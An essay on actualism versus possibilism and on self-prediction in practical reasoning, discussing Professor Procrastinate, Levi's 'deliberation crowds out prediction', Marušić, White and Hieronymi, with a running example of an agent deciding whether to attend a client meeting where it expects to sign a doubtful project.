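Behaviour outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that people were slow to cancel health club memberships, and attributed this to present bias that the members did not fully recognise. Fudenberg and Levine reply that people have had plenty of chances to learn how impulsive they are, but new members may know little about how unpleasant the exercise will be or how much it will benefit them. Members could therefore be slow to cancel because they misjudge the exercise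 rather than their own impulsiveness.

People can also be too pessimistic about their self-control. In a 2023 online experiment by Claes Ek and Margaret Samahita, people worked on a tedious task with tempting YouTube videos available and could pay to have the videos removed. Some were willing to pay more than the temptation would have cost them in lost earnings. This need not be a mistake, because Gul and Pesendorfer's agent would also pay to avoid the discomfort of resisting. But if the discomfort is small, these people are paying for protection they don't need.

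The agent with the project could make the same error. If its true chance of signing is 0.2 rather than 0.8, a colleague is worth only 2.4 to it. It can use its record of past meetings to correct the estimate, but only if it attended some of them itself, because an agent that always sends the colleague never finds out whether it would have declined.

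## What one ought to do when one will later fail

Sophisticated agents in economics treat a lapse they foresee as a fact to plan around. Such an agent stays away from the meeting if it expects that it would sign once it was in the room. Moral philosophers disagree about whether this is right when the agent could go to the meeting and decline. Some think people should do the best they can, so staying away is giving up too early. Others think people should allow for their own future failings just as they would for anyone else's.

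### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's paper "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986), which adapts an earlier case by Holly Smith. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon present at a job interview. If the professor accepts and writes the review, the student will get an excellent job offer. If he declines, the student will ask someone less helpful and get a weaker offer. If he accepts and writes nothing, the student will get no offer at all. We can give these outcomes illustrative values:

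| Course of action | Value |
|---|---:|
| Accept and write the review | 10 |
| Decline | 5 |
| Accept and not write the review | 0 |

The professor has the time and skill to write the review, and nobody will stop him. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself—And Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*, calls this procrastination "a vice, not a compulsion". The professor knows all this about himself. Whether it is evasive to forecast one's own failure is a separate question.

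Actualists hold that a person ought to do whatever would actually lead to the best outcome. They tell the professor to decline, because 5 is better than 0. Possibilists hold that a person ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action they could follow over the rest of their life. They tell him to accept, because accepting is part of the course worth 10.

Both sides agree that the professor could write the review and that he would not. They disagree about which of the things he could do count as options when he answers the student. In PhilPapers' *actualism and possibilism in ethics*, saying that he "could" write the review means that he would write it if he formed the right intentions at the right times from now on. Smith proposed a stricter test in 1978, under which the professor has the ability now only if wanting now to write the review later would lead him to write it. The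 review passes only the looser test. He will not have direct control over writing it until he is at his desk, and then he will decide against it.

### The two arguments

The possibilist's argument runs as follows.

1. The professor ought to follow the best course of action that he could follow.
2. That course is to accept and write the review.
3. So he ought to accept and write the review.
4. Someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them.
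5. So he ought to accept.

Philosophers call the fourth premise "ought distributes through conjunction". It seems plausible, since a teacher who ought to open the window and shut the door surely ought to open the window. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, trace the debate back to this premise. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that it conflicts with utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever produces the most good. Harold Zellner later gave cases like the professor's, in which an act is part of the best course of action but would turn out badly.

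The actualist's argument starts from the professor's immediate choice.

1. The professor ought to accept only if accepting would turn out better than declining.
2. If he accepted, he would not write the review, and the result would be worth 0.
3. If he declined, the result would be worth 5.
4. So he ought not to accept, and he ought to decline.

*Actualism and Complex Actions* (2009), a blog post, supports the first premise by comparing the professor to someone who needs the cooperation of an unreliable partner, who in the professor's case is himself next week. If you know that your partner will let you down, the fact that the two of you could have cooperated is no reason to do your half. The post contrasts the review with driving to a shop, which also takes many steps but is something a person can settle on now with a single effective decision.

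The actualist's reasoning also works when the professor is unsure what he will do. If he would write the review with probability p, accepting is worth 10p, so he should accept when p is above 0.5. If he writes one in five of the reviews he accepts, accepting is worth 2, so he should still decline.

Jackson and Pargetter complicate the actualist's position by applying the same test to whole courses of action. Accepting and writing would turn out better than anything the professor would do instead, so he ought to accept and write. But he also ought to decline, and he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply. The professor ought to decline only because he would not write the review after accepting. If he did accept and write it, he would have no obligation to decline, so he can avoid leaving any obligation unmet. But Jackson and Pargetter have to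 reject the principle that "ought" distributes, because on their view he ought to accept and write although he ought not to accept.

Jackson and Pargetter explain this by saying that each "ought" belongs to a different set of options. Baker objects with the case of Bob, a tennis player so angry at losing that he would punch his opponent if he went over to shake hands. One adviser tells Bob to walk away, and another tells him to shake hands without violence. On Jackson and Pargetter's view, both advisers are right and don't disagree, though they seem to. Bob also still doesn't know what to do. Other actualists avoid the difficulty by first judging what the person can do immediately, which leaves the professor with only the obligation to decline.

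The actualist's answer also depends on which alternatives he compares. In an example from *Actualism Has Control Issues* (Cohen and Timmerman 2016), a killer named Dexter would murder two people if he did not murder a third, Vince. If we compare killing Vince only with what Dexter would otherwise do, he ought to kill Vince, even though he could refrain from killing anyone. The remedy is to compare killing Vince with everything else Dexter can do at that moment. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) treats this as a question about wording, because everyone agrees that one murder is better than two and that Dexter ought to commit none. But the remedy doesn't settle the professor's case, because he can't write the review at that moment.

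### Excuses and disasters

The main objection to actualism is that it seems to excuse people because of their own vices. A reliable colleague who received the same request would have to accept it and write the review, but the professor may refuse because he is lazy. Baker gives an example with higher stakes, adapted from Jennie Louise. Sarah could prevent an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it. She is afraid of spiders, but she is still able to choose to hold the lever down. If she tried, she would give up and run, and everyone would die. If she sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half the staff will survive. Actualists tell her to sound the alarm. Yet the fact that she would otherwise have chosen to let all her colleagues die seems a poor justification for letting half of them die.

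Timmerman and Swenson (2019), in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, raise a problem about blame for actualism. They find it very plausible that someone is blameless if she does something that is permissible on her evidence and does it for the right reasons. Suppose that Tammy will torture a cat for ten minutes later unless she tortures it for five minutes now. She tortures it now to avoid the greater wrong. If actualism is correct, she has done what she ought to do and is blameless, even though she could have left the cat alone.

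Timmerman and Swenson think that actualists can solve this problem. One possible answer is to blame people for their character instead of their actions. Baker replies by imagining a second player who is just as angry as Bob but controls himself and shakes hands. Both players are at fault for their rage, but the second still seems to have acted better.

These cases are a bigger problem for actualism as an account of blame than as a guide to giving advice. If Sarah would run from the lever, anyone who cared about the staff would tell her to sound the alarm. Possibilists reply that good advice can be false. Fred Feldman gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If the child ought to turn right, we should tell him to turn left. The reply is less convincing when people advise themselves. The professor wants to know what to write back to the student, and he isn't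 trying to trick anyone into doing the right thing.

Possibilists have the opposite problem, because they can recommend an act that would lead to the worst outcome. If we lower the value of accepting and not writing from 0 to −1,000, they still tell the professor to accept, because he could write the review. In a case from Cohen and Timmerman's handbook chapter, a woman would get drunk if she went to a wedding and would kill three pedestrians on the way home. Possibilists tell her to accept the invitation, since she could stay sober. Jackson and Pargetter object that, if possibilism were true, it would be wrong to consider whether one will drink too much when deciding whether to arrange a taxi.

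Possibilism also rarely recommends precommitment. Suppose a strict writing partner would ensure that the professor finished the review but would reduce the value of the outcome by 1. Accepting with the partner's help is then worth 9, and actualists recommend it over declining. Possibilists compare it with accepting and writing unaided, which is worth 10, so they tell him to accept without the partner. He does so, fails to finish the review, and the result is worth 0. Possibilists would also advise against sending the colleague to the client or using the restricted savings account, because an agent that could restrain itself without any loss has no reason to accept a loss in exchange for help.

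The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related case in which possibilism also excuses a vice. Andy can give to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for giving. But he will give only if he reads. Possibilists permit the video games because he could still give afterwards, and playing then giving would be as good as reading then giving.

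Possibilists answer the charge of recommending disasters by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. The professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review. Given that he won't write it, he has a conditional obligation to decline. This gives him sensible advice only if he may treat his future failure as given. Lloyd Humberstone's example, which Baker quotes, shows that people aren't always entitled to treat their future wrongdoing this way. If you are going to stab your neighbour, you ought to use the shorter knife. It doesn't follow that you ought to stab your neighbour with the shorter knife, because you can decide right now not to stab anyone. The professor, however, can't make any decision now that will get the review written. The views between actualism and possibilism start from this difference in control.

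### What a decision now would secure

On Douglas Portmore's view, securitism, a course of action is an option only if the agent could secure it by what they intend now. What the professor ought to do therefore depends on why he would fail to write the review. Suppose that he will put the review off whatever he resolves today. His only options are declining, worth 5, and accepting without writing, worth 0, so he ought to decline. Now suppose that he would accept only to get rid of the student, with no intention of writing, but that he would write the review if he resolved today to do so. Accepting and writing is then an option, and he ought to take it. His present bad intentions are no excuse for declining. Earlier actualists would say that even this professor ought to decline, because his acceptance would in fact be a lie.

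Cohen and Timmerman argue that earlier forms of actualism go wrong about control in this way. In their example, a sadistic doctor named Suzy can cure a patient completely with two injections of one drug or partially with two injections of another. Any other treatment will kill him. She will in fact give him nothing. If she started the complete cure, she would withhold the second injection, but she would finish the partial cure if she started it. Actualists conclude that she ought to start the partial cure. They take it as given that she would withhold the second injection of the complete cure, but not that she will withhold the first. Yet by stipulation she has the same control over both. Cohen and Timmerman think an act's timing alone should not make this difference.

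Cohen and Timmerman propose that the actualist should count as options only the courses of action under the agent's intentional control, meaning those the agent would carry out if it formed certain intentions it can form now. If Suzy can secure both injections of the complete cure by deciding on them now, she ought to give both. If nothing she decides now would secure the second injection, she ought to start the partial cure. They defend this as the best form of actualism, without claiming that it is true.

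Portmore's account differs in what it holds fixed about the agent's mind. He asks what the agent would do if it had both suitable intentions and permissible background attitudes, including beliefs and desires. In one example, a man will eat a healthy dinner instead of pizza only if he irrationally believes that his life depends on it. The dinner is not an option for him, since it would require an impermissible belief. But an agent's actual bad attitudes need not restrict its options. In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore argues that people have as much control, in the relevant sense, over attitudes that respond to reasons as over their actions. These attitudes include beliefs, desires and intentions, but not feelings such as hunger and tiredness, since someone may still feel hungry while knowing that they have eaten enough.

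Cohen and Timmerman reply that beliefs and desires are not up to us in the way decisions are, because we can change them only over time and through other acts, such as reviewing the evidence. They illustrate the danger of ignoring this difference with the case of General Ripper, who can press a button at 12:01 and again at 12:02. If he presses it twice, nothing happens. If he never presses it, an innocent man receives a brief electric shock. If he presses it only once, the man receives the shock and the world ends. Ripper so badly wants the man to be shocked that, whatever he intends at noon, he will not press the button at 12:02. With decent desires he would press it twice, so on Portmore's account he ought to press it at 12:01. But he would not press it again, and the world would end. Cohen and Timmerman hold his desires fixed and conclude that he ought not to press it at all.

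Ripper's desire is a component, and planning as though it were already gone would be disastrous. Cohen and Timmerman's account therefore fits a planner's situation better than Portmore's does, at least when the component will still be there after the decision.

Their account shares another difficulty with securitism, the one Jacob Ross calls the nonratifiability problem. The advice can change before the time comes to act, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose that the professor would write a short note worth 7 if he decided on it today, but that no decision today would secure the full review. Today, he ought to accept and write the note. But when he sits down to work, the full review will be under his control, and he ought to write that instead. Cohen and Timmerman consider this a serious problem, since it is hard to see how he can be obligated to write a note that he will inevitably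 be obligated not to write. The reversal is less worrying for planning. Accepting is better than declining because he can expect to write the note, and he is free to do more if he later finds himself willing.

### Two senses of "ought"

A condition about control does not rule out every excuse. Timmerman and Cohen, in *Moral Obligations*, describe Gabi, who has $500 and wants a games console. If she keeps the money until tomorrow, she could save three lives with it then, but she will buy the console instead, whatever she intends now. So she buys it today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. If what she ought to do depends only on what she can control at the time, buying the console today is permissible, though buying it tomorrow would be wrong. This seems to excuse her too easily.

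Timmerman and Cohen conclude that "ought" has two senses, a view they call hybridism. In the first sense, a person ought to choose the best course that their present intentions can secure. This sense guides action, because following it minimises wrongdoing in the person's actual circumstances. In the second sense, a person can fail to do what they ought to do even when nothing they decide now would secure it. In the first sense the professor ought to decline the review, but in the second he ought to accept and write it, and we may criticise him if he doesn't.

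They offer two versions. In the single-obligation version, the professor's only moral obligation is the one possibilists describe, and the action-guiding "ought" is a matter of practical reason. In the dual-obligation version, he also has the obligations he would have now if he had always done what he ought to and his character had improved as a result. The versions differ on someone who has just come into existence with a fully formed bad character. In the single-obligation version, this person ought to do the best they could. In the dual-obligation version, they have no past failings to correct for, so they have only the action-guiding obligation.

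Baker reaches a similar division by a different argument. Baker prefers a model of agency, which draws on Plato and Gary Watson, in which the real agent is a person's rational capacities, and these manage the person's non-rational dispositions with imperfect skill. The rational capacities correspond closely to the planner, and the dispositions to its components. Baker accepts that this model revises the ordinary picture, in which Bob's temper is as much a part of him as his judgement. A person is strictly free to do something if trying would guarantee success, and loosely free if trying would have a reasonable chance of success. Strict freedom determines what we should advise people to do, and loose freedom determines what society can hold them accountable for.

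### Compulsion, craving and wishful belief

The professor's failure could have quite different causes. Suppose in each case that he would not write the review whatever he decided today.

If an irresistible compulsion would keep him from writing the review, no schedule of intentions would get it written, so he could not accept and write even in the possibilist's sense. Possibilists therefore agree with everyone else that he ought to decline, and neither form of hybridism implies that he is obligated to write. This would change if he could get treatment first, because he would then have a course of action open to him that includes writing the review.

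Suppose instead, as in the original case, that he would crave television each evening and could resist but would not. Actualists tell him to decline and possibilists tell him to accept. Cohen and Timmerman's account requires him to decline, since no intention he can form today would ensure that the review gets done. Portmore's answer depends on whether he would resist if he cared about the student as much as he should. The craving, like hunger, may not respond to reasons, but his indifference to the student is an attitude he ought not to have.

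In the third case, the professor wishfully believes that the review will take an afternoon, when it will take three days. He will start too late and give up. He could begin on Monday and finish on time, so possibilists say he ought to accept. Actualists say he ought to decline, because he would give up. Portmore's account treats the belief as fixed only if the professor is incapable of correcting it now. If he can correct it, and would write the review if he did, accepting and writing it is an option. But if the belief persists however often he looks at his record, as the conviction about the project does, he lacks that capacity and ought to decline. On Cohen and Timmerman's account, he ought to decline either way, because he can't remove the belief simply by deciding to.

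| View | Compulsion | Resistible craving | Wishful belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actualism | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Possibilism | Decline | Accept | Accept |
| Portmore's securitism | Decline | Accept if caring more would lead him to write | Accept if he can correct the belief in time |
| Intentional control | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Hybridism, action-guiding "ought" | Decline | Decline | Decline |
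| Hybridism, other "ought" | No obligation to write | Write the review | Depends on the version |

The last entry depends on whether better moral character would have helped. In the dual-obligation version, Timmerman and Cohen imagine the person with the same skills and capacities but better character, meaning roughly a greater willingness to give up their own interests for others. A more generous professor might well resist the television. But if he still thought the review would take an afternoon, he would start just as late, so the actual professor has no further obligation to write it. In the single-obligation version, he does have that obligation, since he could have started on Monday.

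A wishful belief also distorts the professor's forecast of his own behaviour. If he has finished one such review in ten, accepting is worth 1 on the evidence. But if he feels 90 per cent sure of finishing this one, accepting seems worth 9, and even a convinced actualist would then accept. In the comments on *Actualism and Complex Actions*, Portmore asks about a professor who has every reason to expect that he will write the review but would not write it. The post's author replies that this professor ought rationally, but not objectively, to accept. The wishful professor's record, however, gives him good reason to expect failure. He ought to decline in both senses, but the belief that would make him fail also keeps him from seeing this. A craving need not have this effect, since someone can know exactly how often they give in to it.

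For possibilists, the difference between "cannot" and "will not" can reverse the verdict. For actualists, it makes no difference to today's choice, as Portmore also suggests in the comments. A professor who never has any control over whether he writes the review should decline for the same reason as one who will freely put it off. On the view based on intentional control, what matters is whether a decision now would secure the later act. By that standard, a compulsion and a craving are alike today if no present decision would overcome either. They differ if the professor accepts anyway and sits down at his desk. He can then decide to resist the craving, and on all these views he should write, but he still can't decide to be rid of the compulsion.

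The agent with the project is in the same position. Going to the meeting and declining would be best, but the agent will probably sign, so going is worse on average than staying away. Possibilists hold that the agent should go if it could decline once there. On the other views, it should stay away unless a decision made this evening to decline would hold. When the agent makes this evening's choice, describing signing as something it can't help does little harm. At the meeting, the same description would be a serious mistake if the agent could still decline, because it would be treating as fixed what it had to decide.

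## May an agent predict itself while deciding?

An agent that stays away from the meeting because it would probably sign is using a prediction of its own free choice as a reason. Many philosophers find this suspicious. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines a friend who comes into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that savings or home repairs would be better, but insists that he is only predicting what anyone who knows him would predict. He seems to be speculating about something he ought to decide. White calls this a kind of bad faith, Sartre's term for evading responsibility for one's choices. Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart had gone further in 1958, arguing that people who claim to predict their own actions with certainty from past experience imply that those actions will be in some way involuntary.

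### Betting on one's own choice

On the strictest view, an agent cannot usefully assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and Isaac Levi later gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a weak and a strong thesis. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing it fully believes rules the option out. The strong thesis is that it should not assign a probability to taking any particular option, although it can be certain that it will take one of them.

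Levi's main argument uses bets. Suppose the agent knows that declining the project is worth 0 and accepting it −12, and that it has full control over which it does. Someone offers it a bet that costs 9 and pays 10 if it declines. It now has four options:

| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decline the project | +1 | 0 |
| Accept the project | −21 | −12 |

Declining and taking the bet is the best option at any price below 10. Decision theorists often measure someone's probability for an event by the highest price they would pay for such a bet, divided by the prize. By this measure, the agent is certain that it will decline. Accepting is then not a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it is not an option either. The agent has only one option left, so there is nothing for the principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi concludes that an agent should not use probabilities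 for its own options to calculate expected values. He thinks such probabilities are useless, but he doesn't think it is incoherent to have them.

Spohn argued that the appeal of a bet on one's own act depends on the gain, not the odds. Suppose accepting a project is worth −12 to an agent, and the agent can bet that it will accept. One bet costs 5 and pays 20, and another costs 185 and pays 200. Either bet gains the agent 15 if it accepts, which raises the value of accepting to +3, so the agent would take either bet and accept. An outsider would need to think acceptance more than 25 per cent likely to take the first bet, and more than 92.5 per cent likely to take the second. We therefore can't infer from the agent's willingness to bet how likely it thought it was to accept.

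Hájek replies in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that betting prices are a poor measure of probability when the bet affects the event. He is almost certain to fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying. He also denies that certainty about a choice leaves the agent with only one option. An agent may be sure that it will choose rationally and still need time to work out which option is rational, and someone who is certain to order red wine is still able to order white. The strong thesis would also rule out probabilities for some matters that the agent isn't deciding. If Hájek were choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believed that his wife would worry if and only if he went to Iraq, he could not assign a probability to her worrying.

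Some models of choice use these probabilities. In Brian Skyrms's model, an agent deliberates by repeatedly shifting probability towards whichever act currently looks better. Huttegger (2023) develops a more general version in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that the dispute is often about what people mean by words such as "intention" and "belief".

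White accepts a narrower point, which is enough for the project. Suppose you are deciding whether to get up and judge that you will probably stay in bed. Leaving aside forecasts that help cause the act, your forecast is no reason to stay in bed or to get up, because you can still act against it. Similarly, once the agent is in the client's room and can decide, its 0.8 probability of signing is no reason for or against signing.

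The evening before, the agent is choosing whether to attend, and signing the next day is not yet one of its options. Levi allows an agent to assign probabilities to acts that it does not control at the time. At that point the agent can only take or refuse a bet on the act, and how much it should pay depends on how likely the act is. It should pay no more than 2 for a bet that pays 10 if it declines to sign. Levi adds that the agent's preference for declining is irrelevant to this price, as long as the agent avoids wishful thinking. The crowding-out thesis therefore gives the agent no reason to ignore the forecast when it decides whether to attend.

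### Promising against the odds

Berislav Marušić's objection to self-prediction, in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), also covers future choices. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, explains it with two cases adapted from his book. In the first, a philosopher is thinking of running a marathon and has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. In the second, she always keeps such resolutions, but the race admits runners by lottery and she has a 30 per cent chance of a place. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but it is up to her whether she keeps training, whereas she can't decide to win the lottery.

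If the philosopher trusts her record, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. If she believes she will run, she seems to be ignoring the evidence. And if people resolved to do things only when they were likely to succeed, they could seldom commit to anything hard, such as giving up smoking or staying married for life.

Marušić answers that when something is up to us, we should settle whether we will do it by weighing the reasons for and against doing it. When we instead rely on evidence of what we would do if we decided to, we treat it as if it were not up to us, which he calls epistemic evasion. Someone considering a promise of lifelong fidelity should therefore ask whether fidelity is worth what it demands. If it is, they should promise, and can believe that they will keep the promise because they have decided to.

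Marušić still accepts the record as evidence of how difficult something will be. A coffee drinker may decide against quitting because it would be unpleasant and interfere with work, but not because the attempt would probably fail. A habitual gambler who has decided not to gamble may also stay at home because he would probably give in at the casino, since he is now choosing how to carry out that decision. Vavova similarly thinks that smokers should use the statistics on quitting to plan for support, and concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out.

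White answers that people can predict a bad choice without denying that they will be responsible for it. Someone who expects to be cruel on the phone can think that no resolution made now will settle what they say, yet accept that they will choose their words when the time comes. Marušić is right that an unreliable resolution is a fault in a person's agency, but White thinks that the person has to deal with this fault and cannot do so by ignoring the evidence for it. A low chance of following through also doesn't make the reasons for acting irrelevant. In one of White's examples, a criminal named Green stands outside a police station, knowing that if he went in he would probably leave without confessing. He should still go in if confessing matters enough.

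### The phone call and the secret

In White's phone call example, it would be best to call your mother on Mother's Day and be kind, but you have good reason to expect that you would say something cruel. Sending an email instead seems right. White contrasts this with Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and has been told an embarrassing one by a friend. He expects to reveal it eventually, so he reveals it now, when doing so will make him popular. Similarly, a dieter who expects to give up soon sees no point in refusing pizza today. In each case, the person gives up on the best course because they would probably fail to complete it. If only expected value mattered, Pierre's reasoning could be as good as the reasoning for sending the email.

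White explains the difference by the reasons that support the second-best course. Concern for your mother's feelings favours an email over a cruel call, but not over a kind one. Popularity favours telling the secret now over telling it later, but it also favours telling the secret over keeping it, and loyalty has already outweighed popularity in that comparison. White therefore proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint", under which people who expect to fail to take the best course may choose the second-best only if they can justify it without any consideration that also favours it over the best. The constraint is not limited to selfish reasons, since White thinks Pierre would still be wrong to reveal the secret to cheer someone up. Pierre may reveal it now if he would otherwise blurt it out when it would do his friend much more harm, because protecting the friend's reputation does not favour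 telling the secret over keeping it.

White's constraint can require an agent to choose the option with lower expected value. Suppose that staying away from the meeting would lose the agent 11 in the client's goodwill but free an afternoon worth 3. Staying away then loses 8 overall, which is better than the average loss of 9.6 from attending. But the free afternoon is also a reason to prefer staying away to attending and declining, so White's constraint bars the agent from counting it. Staying away then counts as a loss of 11, and the agent ought to attend. The agent loses 1.6 more on average to avoid profiting from its own weakness, although there seems to be nothing wrong with wanting a free afternoon.

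Schwenkler and Bierson make a similar objection in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*. In their example, a billionaire will give a huge sum to charity if you train for a marathon and finish it. You would probably abandon the training, and registering means missing your child's piano recital. They find it incredible that, on White's account, the recital cannot count at all in favour of refusing to register. They also object that White's and Marušić's accounts sometimes rule out considering your own faults as you would other people's. Someone hiring a firefighter would ask whether a candidate was likely to lose courage, and someone offered the job should ask the same about themselves.

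Their own account uses a distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. You might be told that you can't move something because a shelf would fall, which is a bad outcome. When you can't castle in chess because it is against the rules, the rule removes the move from those you may consider at all. Anscombe called considerations of the second kind *logoi*, and they include rules, rights and promises. The likelihood of failure affects how much good an act can be expected to do, but a promise still holds even if the person will probably break it. Someone counting calories may eat a small snack now to avoid a larger one later, but someone keeping a religious fast may not. Pierre owes his friend silence, whereas Leanne's friend has bet her $20 that she can't keep a harmless secret for one evening. Leanne may tell it at a good moment if she is very likely to lose the bet anyway.

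These rules can have exceptions. Someone who has promised to attend a party at a Las Vegas casino may stay away if a relapse into gambling would endanger the family's finances.

Schwenkler and Bierson's account fits the planner better than White's. The agent has not promised to attend the meeting, so it may count the free afternoon. But if it has adopted a rule of declining whenever the evidence puts the probability of success below 0.375, it may not sign tonight for a free dinner on the grounds that it would sign tomorrow anyway. The pizza case is harder for them to explain. They agree with White that the dieter is being evasive, but they allow this kind of reasoning about outcomes, and a diet that only limits calories is a matter of outcomes. They could say that the dieter is rationalising, in which case the fault is in the forecast or the motive, not in breaking a rule.

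White also discusses a difficult case. Patty is giving up smoking but keeps an almost full packet of cigarettes, because she will probably relapse and would then save $10. Her thrift does not count against quitting, so the constraint allows it, but keeping the cigarettes makes a relapse more likely. White is unsure whether this calls for a further constraint, because expected value may already explain her mistake. If quitting is worth $10,000 to her, she should throw the packet away even if doing so raises her chance of success by only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point.

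### Is one's own will part of the situation?

Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, argues that no view will satisfy all our intuitions about such cases, because the intuitions are inconsistent. People choose within a situation that includes objects, other people and their own skills. It is unclear whether it also includes their own will. Baker finds three principles in ordinary moral thinking:

1. If a state of mind would lead you to do wrong in some situation, you have decisive moral reason to avoid that situation, even if you would do the wrong freely, as long as you sacrifice nothing more important.
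2. If you have decisive moral reason to do something, you are justified in doing it.
3. The fact that you would otherwise freely do something worse does not justify an act that would be wrong without that fact.

Suppose it is a minor wrong not to phone your mother on Mother's Day. The first two principles imply that you are justified in not phoning, and the third implies that you are not. Baker adds an exception to the second principle for people who cannot meet all their obligations, but this doesn't help, since you could phone and be kind. Baker concludes that philosophers prove little by showing that a rival view has absurd consequences, because every view conflicts with something people believe. Philosophers need an independent reason for giving up one of the principles.

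Baker prefers to solve this with the model mentioned earlier, which identifies the real agent with a person's rational capacities. A bad temper, which these capacities control imperfectly, is then part of the situation, like a slippery floor. Treating the temper this way, like describing the signature as something the agent can't help, does less harm the evening before the meeting than during it.

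Pamela Hieronymi, in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes asking whether you will do something from asking whether to do it, and so avoids having to place the will inside or outside the situation. A tennis player can conclude that she will lose a match from evidence about her opponent, or decide to lose it because of what she would gain. Either way, she expects to lose, but on different grounds. A prediction cannot replace a decision. Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and will make you decide to take a walk at lunchtime. You may be sure that they will succeed, but you will not walk intentionally until you decide to. A prediction can still help someone decide. The tennis player, for example, might predict that she would lose anyway and throw the match to save her strength.

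Hieronymi begins with cases in which people predict that they will do what they think best. A close friend tells you that you will adopt a child, and you believe her, but you still have to think through the reasons and decide. If this is possible, then Levi's weak thesis is false, because you can be certain what you will choose and still have a choice to make. On Hieronymi's view, deciding is usually unreasonable only when the outcome does not depend on what you decide. This is a different matter from certainty:

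| | The decision makes no difference | The decision makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Dying eventually | Taking a job you are sure to take |
| Uncertain | A 30 per cent risk of a genetic illness | Signing for the project |

When a decision makes no difference, she recommends accepting the fact and planning around it, which she calls a "fatalistic attitude". People may also have to plan around their own later decisions, but something has gone wrong if they cannot rely on themselves. She considers this an ordinary form of weakness of will, and reserves "bad faith" for two kinds of pretence that Sartre described. Some people pretend that a prediction settles the matter without a decision from them, as the friend with the windfall seems to do. Others, like Sartre's gambler, pretend that a resolution settles the future without further effort. Pierre does neither. On her account, he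 goes wrong by acting on the kind of reason that he himself thinks would make a later betrayal a poor decision.

### Forecasting the component

The planner's conviction that the project will succeed is not one of its options, so Levi's thesis doesn't apply. Nor is the conviction up to the planner in Marušić's sense, so the planner evades no decision by predicting that the conviction will return tomorrow. It can use this prediction even while it is deciding. In the client's room, it can reason that it was going to feel certain whatever the evidence, and leave the probability of success at 0.3. But if it can still decline, it should not reason that it was always likely to sign and might as well do so.

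A bet would not reliably distinguish what the planner can decide from what it can't. If a bonus of 50 for declining makes the agent decline, its signature responds to incentives. But in Hájek's example, sleep also responds to a bet, and nobody can fall asleep just by deciding to.

In a borderline case, effort might weaken the conviction. Suppose the agent can read a file on its failed projects on the morning of the meeting, and the time this takes lowers its payoff by 1. If it reads the whole file, the conviction usually weakens, and the probability of signing falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Attending is then worth −1 − 0.4 × 12 = −5.8, compared with −9.6 if it does not read. But on nine out of ten past mornings, the agent put the file down after a few pages, and reading those had no effect on the conviction.

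The evening before, the agent could send a colleague for 6. If it takes for granted that it will read the file, it will go itself, to save 0.2. Given its record, however, going itself with a plan to read the file is worth −1 − (0.1 × 4.8 + 0.9 × 9.6), or about −10.1, so it should send the colleague. Marušić could allow sending the colleague as a way of not signing, just as he allows the gambler to stay at home. But if the agent must settle whether it will read the file by asking whether reading is worthwhile, it will conclude that it will, and the colleague will seem unnecessary.

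If no colleague is available in the morning, the planner can decide to read the file. It should, because −5.8 is better than −9.6, and having given up before is no reason to give up again. If it put the file down because it always does, it would be pretending that the prediction had settled the choice. But it can still use the 0.4 when deciding whether to attend, because it cannot decide now what it will do in the client's room.

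The effort can therefore fail because the agent reads the whole file and still feels certain, or because it stops reading. Marušić counts something as entirely up to us when we can fail at it only by not trying hard enough or long enough. By that test, finishing the file is entirely up to the agent, but getting rid of the conviction is not if the agent could finish and still feel certain.

A real agent may not know how reading the whole file would affect its conviction. If it has felt certain at all ten meetings, it may conclude that nothing can weaken the conviction, even though it finished the file before only one of them. It has good evidence about its reading habits but very little about the component. It would need to finish the file on several more mornings before it could reasonably treat the conviction as fixed.

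## Which parts of the decision procedure are held fixed

To compare accepting the project with declining it, an agent has to imagine doing each and ask what else would be different. It should obviously imagine a different bank balance. It is less obvious whether it should also imagine having had a different character all along, or imagine that someone who predicted its choice last week predicted something else. Decision theorists disagree about this even for agents with full control of themselves. An agent with a component it cannot control must also decide whether to imagine that component behaving differently.

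### Three ways of imagining another choice

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write three theories as versions of the expected-utility formula:

value of a = Σ P(o if a) × U(o),

where o is a possible outcome and U(o) its utility. The theories differ only in what they mean by "if a".

In evidential decision theory, P(o if a) is the probability of o given the news that the agent has done a. The agent holds constant only what it already knows. Everything else correlated with the act varies with it, including the act's causes.

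In causal decision theory, the agent imagines changing its act and whatever the act causes, but holds fixed the past, its own character and any predictions others have already made.

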